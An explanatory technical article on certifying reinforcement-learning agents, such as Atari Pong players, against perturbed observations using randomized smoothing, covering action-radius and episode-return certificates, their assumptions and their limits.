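# Randomized smoothing of reinforcement learning policies against perturbed observations

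## What a certificate for an agent has to state

Randomized smoothing is a technique for proving that a machine-learning system will keep giving the same output when somebody tampers slightly with its input. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and, from 2021 on, extended it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how to act. The defender adds random noise to everything the trained system observes and gets a certificate. This is a mathematical guarantee, at a stated level of confidence, that no tampering below a certain size can change a particular action, or push the total reward below a certain figure.

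### Agents, observations and returns

The agent is the learning system, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This setup is called a Markov decision process. The agent does not necessarily have access to the state itself. It receives an observation, a list of numbers that depends on the state and may leave out parts of it. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, the horizon (H) is the number of time steps in it, and the return is its total reward.

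Pong is an Atari table-tennis game with two paddles and a ball. The state consists of the positions and speeds of these objects, but the agent receives only pictures. The usual preparation turns each picture grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and rescales each pixel's brightness to a number between 0 and 1. A single frame does not show which way the ball is going, so the agent gets the last four frames stacked together. Each frame has 7,056 numbers, so the agent receives 28,224 per decision. A full game runs until one player has 21 goals. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses a shorter version that ends with the first goal for its main Pong experiments. The return is then 1 if the agent scores and 0 if the opponent does, and an episode typically lasts about 100 time steps.

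Many agents choose their actions using a Q-function. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than earlier ones. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the stacked frames as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action. During training, an algorithm adjusts each estimate towards the reward the agent has just received plus the highest estimate for the next state. The trained agent follows a greedy policy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

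### A small change in the picture

Suppose an attacker sits between the game and the agent and alters the pictures the agent receives. This is an observation perturbation. It changes the policy's input but not the true state of the game, so the ball's position and motion stay the same. The attacker hopes the agent will pick a bad action and do worse in the real game.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that policies are easy to attack through their observations. It tested policies for four Atari games, including Pong, trained with three algorithms, including DQN. For each pixel, the attack computes the direction of change that would most reduce the policy's preference for its highest-ranked action, then moves all pixels by the same small amount in those directions. In many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half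 or more. The brightness levels of a standard 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart on this scale, so saving the image in that format removes a change of 0.001. An attacker therefore needs write access to the unrounded numbers to use a perturbation this small, which not every attacker will have. When the attacker could instead change a few pixels by a lot, the best perturbation for one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one. Attacks computed on one policy also worked, though less well, on other policies for the same game, so the attacker does not need a copy of the policy under attack. The averages come from only ten episodes each, but the effect is large, and *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) independently found at the same time that very small perturbations fool such policies.

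Training an agent against generated attacks often helps, but it gives only limited evidence of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) argues that, for image classifiers, the most one can conclude about such a defence is that a specific attack failed to find a weakness, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the same cycle of attacks and defences for reinforcement-learning agents. A certificate is meant to end this cycle by covering every perturbation up to a given size, including those nobody has thought of yet.

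### The certificate for a classifier

The classifier case is simpler and contains most of the idea. Let f be any classifier that assigns a label to an image x. Smoothing builds a second classifier g out of it. To label x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, passes the noisy image to f, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the label that f gives most often. Write pA for the probability that f gives the winning label under noise and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every perturbed image x + δ as long as the l2 size of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is smaller than

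R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Adding noise makes a guarantee possible because it limits how much an attacker can change the distribution of inputs that f receives. The noisy versions of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the centre of the cloud by δ without changing its shape. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f, which receives only noisy images, gets mostly similar inputs from both. If f gives a label to 90% of the old cloud, it must therefore give the same label to a good part of the new one.

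How small could that part be, in the worst case? The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, settles this. Imagine that an opponent may design f freely, subject to one condition: the region of images that get the winning label must contain 90% of the old cloud. The opponent wants this region to contain as little as possible of the new cloud. By the lemma, the best strategy is to rank all points by how likely they are under the new cloud relative to the old one, and to fill the region from the bottom of the ranking until it holds the required 90%. For two Gaussians of the same shape this relative likelihood rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not change at right angles to it. So the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by the length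 of δ, written ‖δ‖, leaves a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

for the winning label. Any real network does at least this well. With two labels, g keeps its answer while this number stays above one half, which is to say while ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), and that is what the formula for R comes to when pB = 1 − pA.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. Under a perturbation of size 0.3, the winning label has a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. At size 0.64, the guaranteed probability falls to 50% and the certificate no longer applies.

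On a single Pong frame, an attacker limited to a perturbation of length 0.64 could change one pixel by 0.64, or all 7,056 pixels by about 0.0076 each, which is roughly two levels of an 8-bit image. With σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector for one frame has length 0.5 × 84 = 42, about 65 times the certified size. The defence uses this large random change to mask the attacker's small deliberate one, and it only works if f can still recognise the image with the noise added.

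More noise allows certificates at larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got 67% ordinary accuracy with σ = 0.25 and could certify a correct label at radius 0.5 for 49% of images. With σ = 1.0, they could certify correct labels at radius 3.0 for 12% of images, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, so it holds for networks of any size or design. It is also tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because the flat-boundary classifier above fails just beyond R.

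Two qualifications carry over to agents. First, nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the defender samples and puts a lower confidence bound for pA and an upper one for pB into the formula. Second, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate shows only that the output is stable, and a wrong output can be as stable as a right one. Their example is a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 whatever the input, so that every image gets a worthless certificate.

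### Two ways to smooth a policy

A greedy policy resembles a classifier whose labels are actions. There are two ways to add noise to it, and both start from the base policy, which is the trained policy before smoothing.

The σ-randomized policy adds a fresh noise vector to the observation at each time step, then applies the base policy to the result. Kumar and colleagues call this method policy smoothing. It adds almost no computation at run time, since the network still runs only once per step. However, the policy's actions are random, so it may move the paddle up the first time it receives a given set of frames and down the next.

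At each step, the locally smoothed policy makes many noisy copies of the observation, averages each action's Q-value across them, and takes the action with the highest average. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies per step in their experiments, which requires 10,000 evaluations of the network where the base policy needs one. With that many copies the randomness nearly cancels out, so it makes sense to treat the policy as taking a single action in a given state and to ask how large a perturbation would have to be to change it.

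Every certificate described here applies to the smoothed policy, not the base policy. Reporting that "a DQN agent" has a certified score can obscure this. If someone computes the certificate and then turns the noise off, perhaps because the agent plays better without it, the certificate no longer applies. If the base policy cannot cope with noisy observations, the smoothed agent will have poor clean performance (the return when nobody attacks), and a guarantee that it will not do much worse has little value. Developers therefore usually train the base policy on noisy observations from the start.

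### Four things to name

Unlike a classifier, which makes one prediction per input, an agent acts repeatedly, its actions affect what it observes next, and an attacker can perturb the observation at every step. The claim "this agent is certifiably robust to perturbations of size 0.5" is therefore not specific enough to check.

To begin with, 0.5 in what norm, and over what period? Gaussian noise goes naturally with the l2 norm, and most of the work on agents uses it. But there are two ways to ration the attacker. A per-step budget (ε) is the largest l2 size of the perturbation at each single time step. An episode budget (B) is the largest l2 size of all the perturbations of an episode taken together, as if someone had laid them end to end in one long vector. Wu and colleagues work with ε and Kumar and colleagues with B. An attacker who spends the full ε at each of H steps uses up

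B = √(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√H.

In Pong, a change of 0.001 to every pixel of one new frame has l2 size 0.001 × 84 = 0.084. If the attacker does this to each new frame for 100 steps, the total is 0.084 × √100 = 0.84. A guarantee for an episode budget of 0.84 therefore implies one for a per-step budget of 0.084 over 100 steps, but the reverse does not hold. The episode guarantee also covers an attacker who leaves 99 frames alone and puts the whole 0.84 into the frame where the ball reaches the paddle. The per-step guarantee does not cover this attacker, whose change to that frame is ten times the per-step budget. Because the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, a fixed per-step budget ε corresponds to a larger episode budget B as episodes get longer.

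When an agent observes a stack of frames, papers can differ on which frames the attacker may alter and when. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the attacker may alter each frame only once, when it is new, and the alteration stays while the frame remains in the stack. This is because an attacker might control the camera without controlling the agent's memory. An attacker who could rewrite all four frames at every step would be stronger, so budgets of the same size would not be comparable across the two settings.

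A claim also has to state what the attacker knows, and when. The standard assumption is that the attacker has full knowledge of the policy. The harder question is whether the attacker must fix all the perturbations before the episode starts or may respond to events. An adaptive adversary chooses each perturbation after seeing the current state and all earlier states, actions, observations and noise. In Pong, such an attacker can wait while the ball is travelling away, see where the agent's paddle has ended up, and perturb the observation only if a small change would make the paddle miss. Even an adaptive adversary does not see the current step's noise, which the defender draws independently of the attacker's choice. Without this condition, the argument about overlapping clouds would fail, because the attacker could tailor the perturbation to the exact noisy picture the base policy is about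 to receive.

Whether a guarantee holds against an adaptive attacker depends on its proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their bounds on the mean and percentiles of the return, as derived, do not apply to an adaptive attacker, while Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that does. Both papers smooth the policy in the same way here, so a reader cannot see this difference from the algorithm alone.

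A certificate also has to state which quantity it protects. It can protect the action in a single state by giving a certified radius, a perturbation size within which the smoothed policy's action provably stays the same. As with classifiers, this does not show that the action is a good one. Alternatively, it can give a certified reward bound, a value below which some summary of the return provably does not fall under any attack within budget. The choice of summary matters a good deal. If an agent under the worst attack scores 20 points in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, its mean return is 18, its median 20 and its minimum 0, and a valid certificate might report any of them. In the one-round version of Pong, the mean return is the probability of winning, so a bound of 0.6 on the mean guarantees a win in at least 60% of rounds in the long run. A bound of 0 would be vacuous, since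 no return in that game can be lower.

The last item is the confidence level. Kumar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use 95%, which the latter write as α = 0.05. The uncertainty comes entirely from sampling, because the defender estimates the smoothed policy's behavior from a finite number of noisy trials, which can by chance make it look more robust than it is. A procedure with 95% confidence produces a false certificate in at most 5% of runs. A true certificate holds for all attacks within the budget, so the 5% is not the share of attacks that succeed. The confidence level may apply to a single state or to a whole episode, and 95% confidence for each state does not imply 95% confidence for hundreds of states at once.

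The table sets out the four choices, with two published certificates as examples.

| The claim must name | Main options | Mean-reward bound for one-round Pong, Kumar and colleagues | Action certificate, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm and budget | Usually l2; ε per step or B per episode | l2, B for the whole episode | l2, a certified radius for one state, to compare with ε |
| What the attacker knows | Perturbations fixed in advance, or adaptive | Adaptive; the current noise stays hidden | Any attacker, adaptive or not |
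| What is certified | An action, or the mean, a percentile or the minimum of the return | Mean return of the σ-randomized policy | The action of the locally smoothed policy |
| Confidence | A level, and what it attaches to | 95%, from 10,000 episodes | α = 0.05 for each state, from 10,000 noisy copies |

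## Certifying the action taken in a single state

Wu and colleagues use a procedure they call CROP-LoAct to compute a distance within which an attacker can move an observation s without changing the action that the locally smoothed policy picks. The procedure adapts the classifier certificate to Q-values. The main obstacle is that the classifier proof works with probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, while a Q-value is an expected reward and can be any size.

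### From Q-values to a radius

For each action a, the smoothed value is the average Q-value under noise,

Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s + Δ, a)], where Δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

The locally smoothed policy takes the action with the largest Q̃. Suppose for now that the network's outputs never leave a known range from Vmin to Vmax. Then the smoothed value can be rescaled to

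q(s, a) = (Q̃(s, a) − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin),

which lies between 0 and 1 and can play the part of a probability. To see why, imagine a classifier that looks at a noisy observation and answers "yes" with a probability equal to the rescaled Q-value of action a. Its overall chance of answering "yes" under noise is q(s, a). The Neyman-Pearson lemma also covers classifiers that decide partly by chance, so the flat-boundary argument for images applies here too. After a perturbation δ, the rescaled value is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ). The same argument in the opposite direction shows that it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ).

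These two limits become simpler on a different scale. Define

η(s, a) = σΦ⁻¹(q(s, a)).

Applying σΦ⁻¹ to both limits gives |η(s + δ, a) − η(s, a)| ≤ ‖δ‖, so η is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than the distance the observation moves. For this step, Wu and colleagues rely on a proof that Salman and colleagues published for image classifiers in 2019.

The radius now takes two lines of algebra. Let a1 be the action with the highest smoothed value, a2 the runner-up, and q1 and q2 their rescaled values. A perturbation δ can lower η for a1 by at most ‖δ‖ and raise η for a2 by at most ‖δ‖. For a2 to catch up, these two changes must close the gap between them, so 2‖δ‖ must be at least σΦ⁻¹(q1) − σΦ⁻¹(q2). Every other action starts further behind than a2 and needs at least as large a perturbation. The action therefore stays the same as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

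r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2)).

This is the classifier formula with rescaled values in place of probabilities. Wu and colleagues also bound Q̃ directly, proving that it changes by at most (Vmax − Vmin)√(2/π)/σ per unit of distance. With q1 = 0.70 and q2 = 0.55, that bound alone would give a radius of 0.094σ. The formula for r gives 0.199σ, so using Φ⁻¹ more than doubles the certified distance.

### What the defender computes

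In practice nobody knows the exact averages or the exact range of the network. CROP-LoAct deals with both problems as follows.

1. Before certifying anything, run the agent for a number of episodes, record the Q-values along the way, and read off estimates of Vmin and Vmax.
2. At each time step, make m copies of the observation, add fresh noise to each, and run the network on all of them.
3. Clip the outputs, so that anything above Vmax becomes Vmax and anything below Vmin becomes Vmin. Then average them for each action.
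4. Take the action with the highest average.
5. Compute the sampling margin √(ln(1/α)/(2m)). If q1 exceeds q2 by at least twice the margin, subtract the margin from q1, add it to q2, and put the results into the formula for r. Otherwise report that certification failed.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds the true mean by more than √(ln(1/α)/(2m)) with probability at most α, and the same bound holds for falling below it. Classifier certificates can use sharper bounds designed for vote counts, but these don't apply to Q-values, which are not counts.

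The proof depends on the clipping in step 3, because the theorem assumes that the function the defender averages stays between Vmin and Vmax. Step 1 estimates that range from a sample of episodes, and the network could easily give a more extreme value on a picture outside the sample, particularly a noisy one. Clipping keeps the function within the range whatever the network outputs, so a bad estimate of the range can weaken the certificate but cannot make it wrong. If the range is too wide, the rescaled values crowd together. Doubling the width around the same midpoint turns 0.70 and 0.55 into 0.60 and 0.525, and the radius falls from 0.199σ to 0.095σ before any allowance for sampling. If the range is too narrow, two good actions can both be clipped to Vmax, and the agent can no longer rank them. The guarantee covers only a policy that clips, so the agent must also clip values when it is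 in use.

Step 4 comes before step 5 because an agent in the middle of a game must act whether or not its action can be certified. CROP-LoAct therefore takes the action with the highest average even when it can prove nothing about that action. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure for images, by contrast, may decline to give a label when the vote is too close.

The theorem applies to exact averages, but an agent estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies of the observation. Even in a state with a certified radius, an attack close to that size may leave the exact averages of the two best actions almost level, and the agent could then pick the runner-up by chance. With 10,000 copies, this should matter only near the edge of the radius.

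### A worked example

Take an invented state in Pong where the averages come out at q1 = 0.70 and q2 = 0.55, with m = 10,000 and α = 0.05. The margin is √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0122. The lead of 0.15 is well above twice that, so certification succeeds. The cautious values are 0.6878 and 0.5622, which gives

r ≈ σ/2 · (0.490 − 0.157) ≈ 0.166σ.

With σ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.0166. A perturbation spread evenly over the 7,056 pixels of one frame stays within this radius if it changes each pixel by at most 0.0166/84 ≈ 0.0002, or about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. If only one pixel changes, it can change by about four levels. The attacks by Huang and colleagues that halved the return in many cases changed every pixel by 0.001, about five times more than this certificate covers. Even this radius relies on favorable assumptions. The best action leads by 15%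 of the whole range of values, which is a very clear choice, and Wu and colleagues found that noise between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most of their Pong agents better than 0.1.

### Why radii are often small

A Q-value counts all future reward, so the range from Vmin to Vmax must cover both hopeless and winning positions. A single action usually changes the expected future reward only a little. For example, if the paddle moves up one frame too late, the agent can correct this in the next frame. The values of the best and second-best actions therefore tend to differ by only a small fraction of the range.

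Suppose the rescaled values are 0.705 and 0.695. Even with unlimited sampling, the radius would be only 0.014σ. With 10,000 copies, the defender cannot certify any radius, because the 0.01 gap between the values is smaller than twice the margin. The defender would need about 60,000 copies to certify anything.

The proof is also pessimistic for Q-values, because it assumes the attacker can lower the best action's value and raise the runner-up's at the same time, each by the theoretical maximum. In a real network the two values probably tend to move together, since an image that looks promising raises both, but the certificate does not account for this.

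A small radius can be harmless, though. Wu and colleagues tracked the radius through rallies in Pong. It was low while a new ball flew towards the opponent, rose as the ball came back towards the agent, and fell sharply once the opponent had missed. In the quiet phases, the agent's choice hardly matters, so the action values are nearly equal and a tiny perturbation may flip the action with little harm. The radius is largest when a wrong move would lose the point. This pattern is reassuring, but it comes from a few rallies of one game, and the theorem does not guarantee it. A network that has failed to learn which action is right in a critical state will also have nearly equal values there, and the radius does not distinguish the two cases.

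For fixed q1 and q2, the radius is proportional to σ, but adding noise also changes q1 and q2. It makes the pictures in each average harder to read, which brings the averages for different actions closer together. If doubling σ cuts the gap between Φ⁻¹(q1) and Φ⁻¹(q2) by more than half, the radius shrinks. This can happen even when the agent still plays well. In Freeway, an Atari game about getting a chicken across a busy road, one of the robustly trained agents that Wu and colleagues tested kept its score at noise levels up to σ = 4.0, but its certified radius peaked at σ = 1.0. The best σ therefore depends on the game and the network, and the defender has to find it by trial.

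### Averaging values or counting votes

Voting is another way to smooth a greedy policy, and it is closer to what Cohen and colleagues did for images. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) find the action with the highest Q-value for each noisy copy of the observation, count it as one vote, and take the action with the most votes. The radius has the same form as before, with the vote shares of the two leading actions in place of q1 and q2. Sun and colleagues object to averaging because it requires an estimate of the network's output range, which may make the radius imprecise. Voting needs no such estimate because vote shares always lie between 0 and 1. Clipping keeps the averaged certificate valid, so their objection applies only to the size of its radii.

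Voting can certify a much larger radius than averaging. If the two actions from earlier, whose averages differ by 0.01, are the only ones available, and the better one scores higher in 95% of the noisy copies, then averaging with unlimited sampling certifies a radius of 0.014σ. Voting certifies σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)) ≈ 1.64σ, more than a hundred times as much. Voting also needs fewer copies. With m = 100 and α = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin is 0.122, so averaging certifies nothing unless one action leads by about a quarter of the whole range. With the same number of copies, voting would still certify about 0.94σ in this example.

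Voting ignores how much better or worse one action is than another. An action that is slightly better in 60% of the noisy copies and disastrous in the other 40% wins the vote, while averaging would reject it. Averaging is the natural choice if the noisy copies represent real uncertainty about the state of the environment. If the noise is only a device for obtaining a certificate, and the base policy nearly always ranks the actions correctly despite it, voting seems clearly better. The two methods define different policies, which may act differently in the same state, so a radius computed for one does not apply to the other.

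Neither method helps when two actions are equally good. If two buttons do the same thing in the game, their values are almost identical and their votes may split evenly. The radius is then close to zero, even though switching between the buttons would do no harm.

### Cost per step and confidence over an episode

With m = 10,000 copies, each step took between 2 and 9 seconds on the graphics cards Wu and colleagues used, and ten episodes of 500 steps took up to 12.5 hours. A deployed agent needs the same time per step. The Atari console draws 60 frames a second and agents commonly act on every fourth, so an agent playing at normal speed has about 0.07 seconds per decision. Newer hardware narrows this gap because the copies are independent and can run in parallel. Using fewer copies also saves time, but the error margin grows in proportion to 1/√m, so cutting m to 100 makes it ten times as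 wide.

Each certificate also has some chance of being false. At α = 0.05 per state, up to 25 certificates in a 500-step episode could be false on average. If the errors are independent, the guaranteed chance that all 500 hold is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, which is less than one in a hundred billion. Strictly, the error allowance per state is 10%, because Wu and colleagues apply α separately to the lower bound for the best action and the upper bound for the runner-up. With more than two actions, every rival needs its own upper bound. In a related calculation for whole episodes, Wu and colleagues put the confidence at (1 − α)ᴺ, where N is the number of possible states under attack that their search explores. They argue that N is typically small because an attacker can usually perturb only a few steps. But this is an extra assumption about the attacker, and at α = 0.05 the confidence falls below one half at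 N = 14.

Action certificates reported at 5% error each do not guarantee a total error of 5% over an episode, but the defender can correct for this by choosing a much smaller α from the start. To cover two bounds at each of 500 steps with a total error of 5%, the defender can set α = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. Because the margin depends on α only through a logarithm, the radius shrinks modestly. In the worked example, the margin widens from 0.0122 to 0.0223 and the radius falls from 0.166σ to 0.140σ.

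### Certificates without noise

One can also certify an action without smoothing, by analysing the network itself to calculate how far its outputs could change when the input varies within a given region. This involves no sampling, so the result is certain, with no failure probability α.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such an analysis to choose actions. Their method, CARRL, starts from the observation the agent has received and assumes that the true one lies within ε of it. It calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that region, then takes the action with the highest bound. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete and impractical for large networks, so CARRL computes a looser bound quickly by passing an interval of possible values through the network layer by layer. The usual unit in these networks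 outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. The unit can be represented exactly if the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, but if the interval straddles zero, the method encloses the unit's output between two straight lines, which loosens the bound.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) shows that CARRL limits how far the chosen action's Q-value can fall below that of the best action for the true observation. It does not guarantee that the action stays the same. This limit is arguably closer to what a user wants, since a stable action can still be bad, but it applies only to the network's own Q-values, which Lütjens and colleagues assume training has made correct. They tested CARRL on balancing a pole on a cart and on steering a simulated vehicle around a pedestrian,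 where the observation is a short list of positions and speeds. The bounds become looser in larger networks with many inputs. Wu and colleagues considered CARRL suitable only for low-dimensional inputs and left it out of their Atari experiments.

The method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does scale to Atari games, because it trains the network to be easy to analyse. The paper calls the attacked decision problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. During training, the method uses a bound of the same general type as CARRL's to check whether a perturbation within the budget might make a DQN rank another action above its preferred one, and penalises the network if so. After training, the same bound certifies individual actions. With a budget of 1/255 per pixel, it certified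 every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

In Pong, this guarantee is much stronger than the one in the worked example above. It allows every pixel to change by a full brightness level, about twenty times as much as 0.0002, although it does not cover the attacker who changes one pixel by four levels. But the method depends on the special training. For an ordinary DQN, the certified share was zero in all four games. It was also zero for agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with the same penalty but with simulated attacks instead of the bound, even though one of those agents still won Pong 21–0 under attack. The zero in that case reflects the looseness of the bound more than the agent's robustness. Smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs.

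## Why certified steps do not add up to a certified episode

A certified radius applies to one action in one state, but most users care about the return of the whole episode. There are two simple ways to extend the guarantee to the return, but both are sound only under conditions that agents often don't meet. One is to certify every action in the episode and conclude that the return cannot change. The other is to treat everything the agent observes during the episode as a single image and apply the classifier certificate to it.

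### Chaining the action certificates

In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Suppose an agent runs once in such an environment without an attacker, and the certified radius is recorded at every step. If an attacker's per-step budget ε is smaller than every recorded radius, the attacked agent starts in the same state as in the recorded run and takes the same action, so it reaches the same second state. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Wu and colleagues conclude that the return under attack equals the return of the recorded run whenever ε is below the smallest radius on the path.

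Under this guarantee, the attacker cannot lower the return at all. If every step has a large enough radius, the guarantee also holds against an adaptive adversary, because a radius covers every perturbation up to its size, however the attacker chooses it. Kumar and colleagues therefore understate earlier step-by-step certificates when they describe them as protection against a non-adaptive adversary. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified every action with their noise-free method. They point out that this also certifies the return, though only for the starting conditions they tested.

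Chaining the certificates of individual steps gives a guarantee only for perturbations below the smallest radius in the episode. In Pong, the smallest radii come when the agent's action matters least, while the ball is far away or out of play, and this happens in every rally. Suppose, with invented figures, that a round has 100 steps, and that the radius is 0.15 in the 20 steps when the ball is near and 0.002 in the other 80. Chaining then gives a guarantee only for ε below 0.002, although the agent withstands perturbations 75 times as large whenever a mistake would lose the point. An attacker with an episode budget B can spend all of it on one step, so B would also have to stay below 0.002.

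### What one changed action can do

The quiet steps still matter. If ε = 0.05, the attacker in this example can change actions only while the ball is far away, but those changes may still cause the agent to miss the ball when it arrives.

That does not follow, because the 20 large radii belong to pictures from the recorded run, in which the paddle was in a particular place. If the attacker changes many of the 80 quiet actions, the paddle may be at the other end of the screen when the ball arrives, and the agent is then in states that the defender has never examined. Even if the defender had examined those states and found large radii, the certified action might be "move up" when the paddle is too far away to reach the ball in time.

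Most changes to a single action are probably harmless in Pong, but the defender can't tell from the radii where a changed action leads. To find out, the defender has to play the alternative action, see which state follows, compute a radius there, and repeat this until the episode ends.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of uncertified steps. If an episode contains n uncertified steps and the attacker can force any of m actions at each, there are mⁿ paths to play through. Zhang and colleagues call this search impractical for typical settings (they print the number as nᵐ, which appears to be a slip). Their method certified 98.4% of steps in BankHeist, so an episode of 1,000 steps would have 16 uncertified ones. With only two possible actions at each, the defender would have to play 2¹⁶ = 65,536 episodes. At RoadRunner's 47.5%, the same calculation gives 2⁵²⁵, a number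 with 159 digits. Both figures assume that the new paths contain as many uncertified steps as the recorded one, and they could contain more. Wu and colleagues prune and search such a tree of paths, which is feasible for short episodes.

### Random environments and continuous actions

In a random environment, the same action can lead to a different state next time, so the recorded path is only one of many that the agent might take. Even if every step has a large radius, the radii describe an episode that may never happen again. Wu and colleagues avoid this in their Atari experiments by using a version of the games in which a random seed, a number chosen at the start, controls all the randomness, but a robot or a car has no such seed. With the seed fixed, their search certifies the return for one given initial state, and they warn against reading it as a guarantee for all initial states.

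Sampling can still provide a partial guarantee. The environment's random events can be treated as settled before the episode starts. If every step of the resulting episode has a radius above ε, no attacker limited to perturbations of size ε can change it. A defender can therefore run many episodes, count those in which every step meets this condition, and estimate the share of all episodes that an attacker cannot alter. Zhang and colleagues compare their position to that in image classification, where many defences can in practice guarantee robustness only on a particular test set.

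The estimate is useful only if most episodes pass at every step, and longer episodes are less likely to. If each step passes independently with probability 99%, then 37% of 100-step episodes pass at every step, but only 0.7% of 500-step episodes do. Chaining gives no guarantee for the other episodes, even if the attacker could have changed only one unimportant action in each.

Chaining also needs a finite list of actions. If the action is a steering angle, almost any perturbation changes it slightly, so there is no radius within which it stays exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues can bound how much such an action changes, but they leave open how to turn that into a bound on the return, which would require knowing how the environment reacts to slightly different actions.

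### Treating the episode as one long input

The other shortcut does not require any action to stay the same. It joins the σ-randomized policy's noise vectors, one per step, end to end into a single vector for the whole episode. For a 100-step round of Pong with one new frame per step, this vector has 705,600 numbers. A function h takes the vector and outputs 1 if the agent wins the round with these numbers added to the frames, and 0 if it loses.

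Without an attacker, the input to h is a Gaussian cloud centred on zero. An attacker who adds a perturbation at each step moves the cloud by a long vector whose length is at most the episode budget B. This looks exactly like the classifier problem, with winning and losing as the two labels. If the agent wins with probability p when nobody attacks, it should win under attack with a probability of at least

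Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.9 and B = σ, the formula gives 61%. This holds however many actions the attacker changes, because the formula concerns only the result of the episode. Wu and colleagues derive their bounds on the mean and percentiles of the return in the same way. They start from a budget of ε per step, so the distance in their formulas is ε√H for an episode of H steps.

Later frames depend on what the agent did earlier, but this is not why the argument fails. The input to h is what the defender and the attacker add to the frames, not the frames themselves. The game is part of h, including every consequence of a changed action, and the classifier theorem makes no assumptions about the function it is applied to. Randomness in the environment is not a problem either, because the theorem also covers functions with random outputs.

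The argument fails for an adaptive adversary because it assumes that the attacker moves the whole cloud, adding the same vector to every point. Each point is one possible sequence of noise vectors, so the perturbations must be the same whatever the noise turns out to be. An attacker who fixes all the perturbations before the episode meets this condition, but an adaptive adversary's perturbations can depend on the noise.

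### How actions leak the noise

The defender does not publish the noise, but an attacker can learn about it from the agent's actions, which are visible and depend on the noisy frame. Suppose the attacker knows the policy and can calculate that, for the current frame, the agent moves the paddle up under half of all possible noise vectors and down under the other half. When the paddle moves up, the attacker learns which half the noise came from. Kumar and colleagues identify this leak as the reason the classifier certificate does not carry over directly. The adaptive adversary defined earlier does not need the leak, since it sees all past noise.

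An attacker can benefit from the noise without trying to decode it. The paddle's position depends on earlier actions, and so on earlier noise. Anyone who waits to attack until the paddle is badly placed is therefore choosing the perturbation according to the noise. The attack by Huang and colleagues does this too, because it calculates a new perturbation from each frame. A guarantee that covered only perturbations fixed in advance would thus exclude most of the attacks researchers use. It would still cover a sticker on a camera lens, provided the sticker changed each picture by the same amount whatever the agent did.

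The argument still holds if the attacker adapts only to events that do not depend on the noise. In Pong, for example, the agent's actions do not affect the ball's path between the serve and the agent's first hit. An attacker who adds a preset pattern when the ball first reaches a certain point on that path, without looking at the paddle, is in effect using perturbations fixed in advance. Once the agent has hit the ball, the ball's path also depends on the noise.

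Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode in which the true observations are fixed and only the noise and the attack vary. At the first step, the noisy versions of the clean and perturbed observations form two overlapping round Gaussian clouds, as they would for an image. The agent's action then reveals something about the noise, so at the second step the attacker can push the observation in a direction that depends on the first step's noise.

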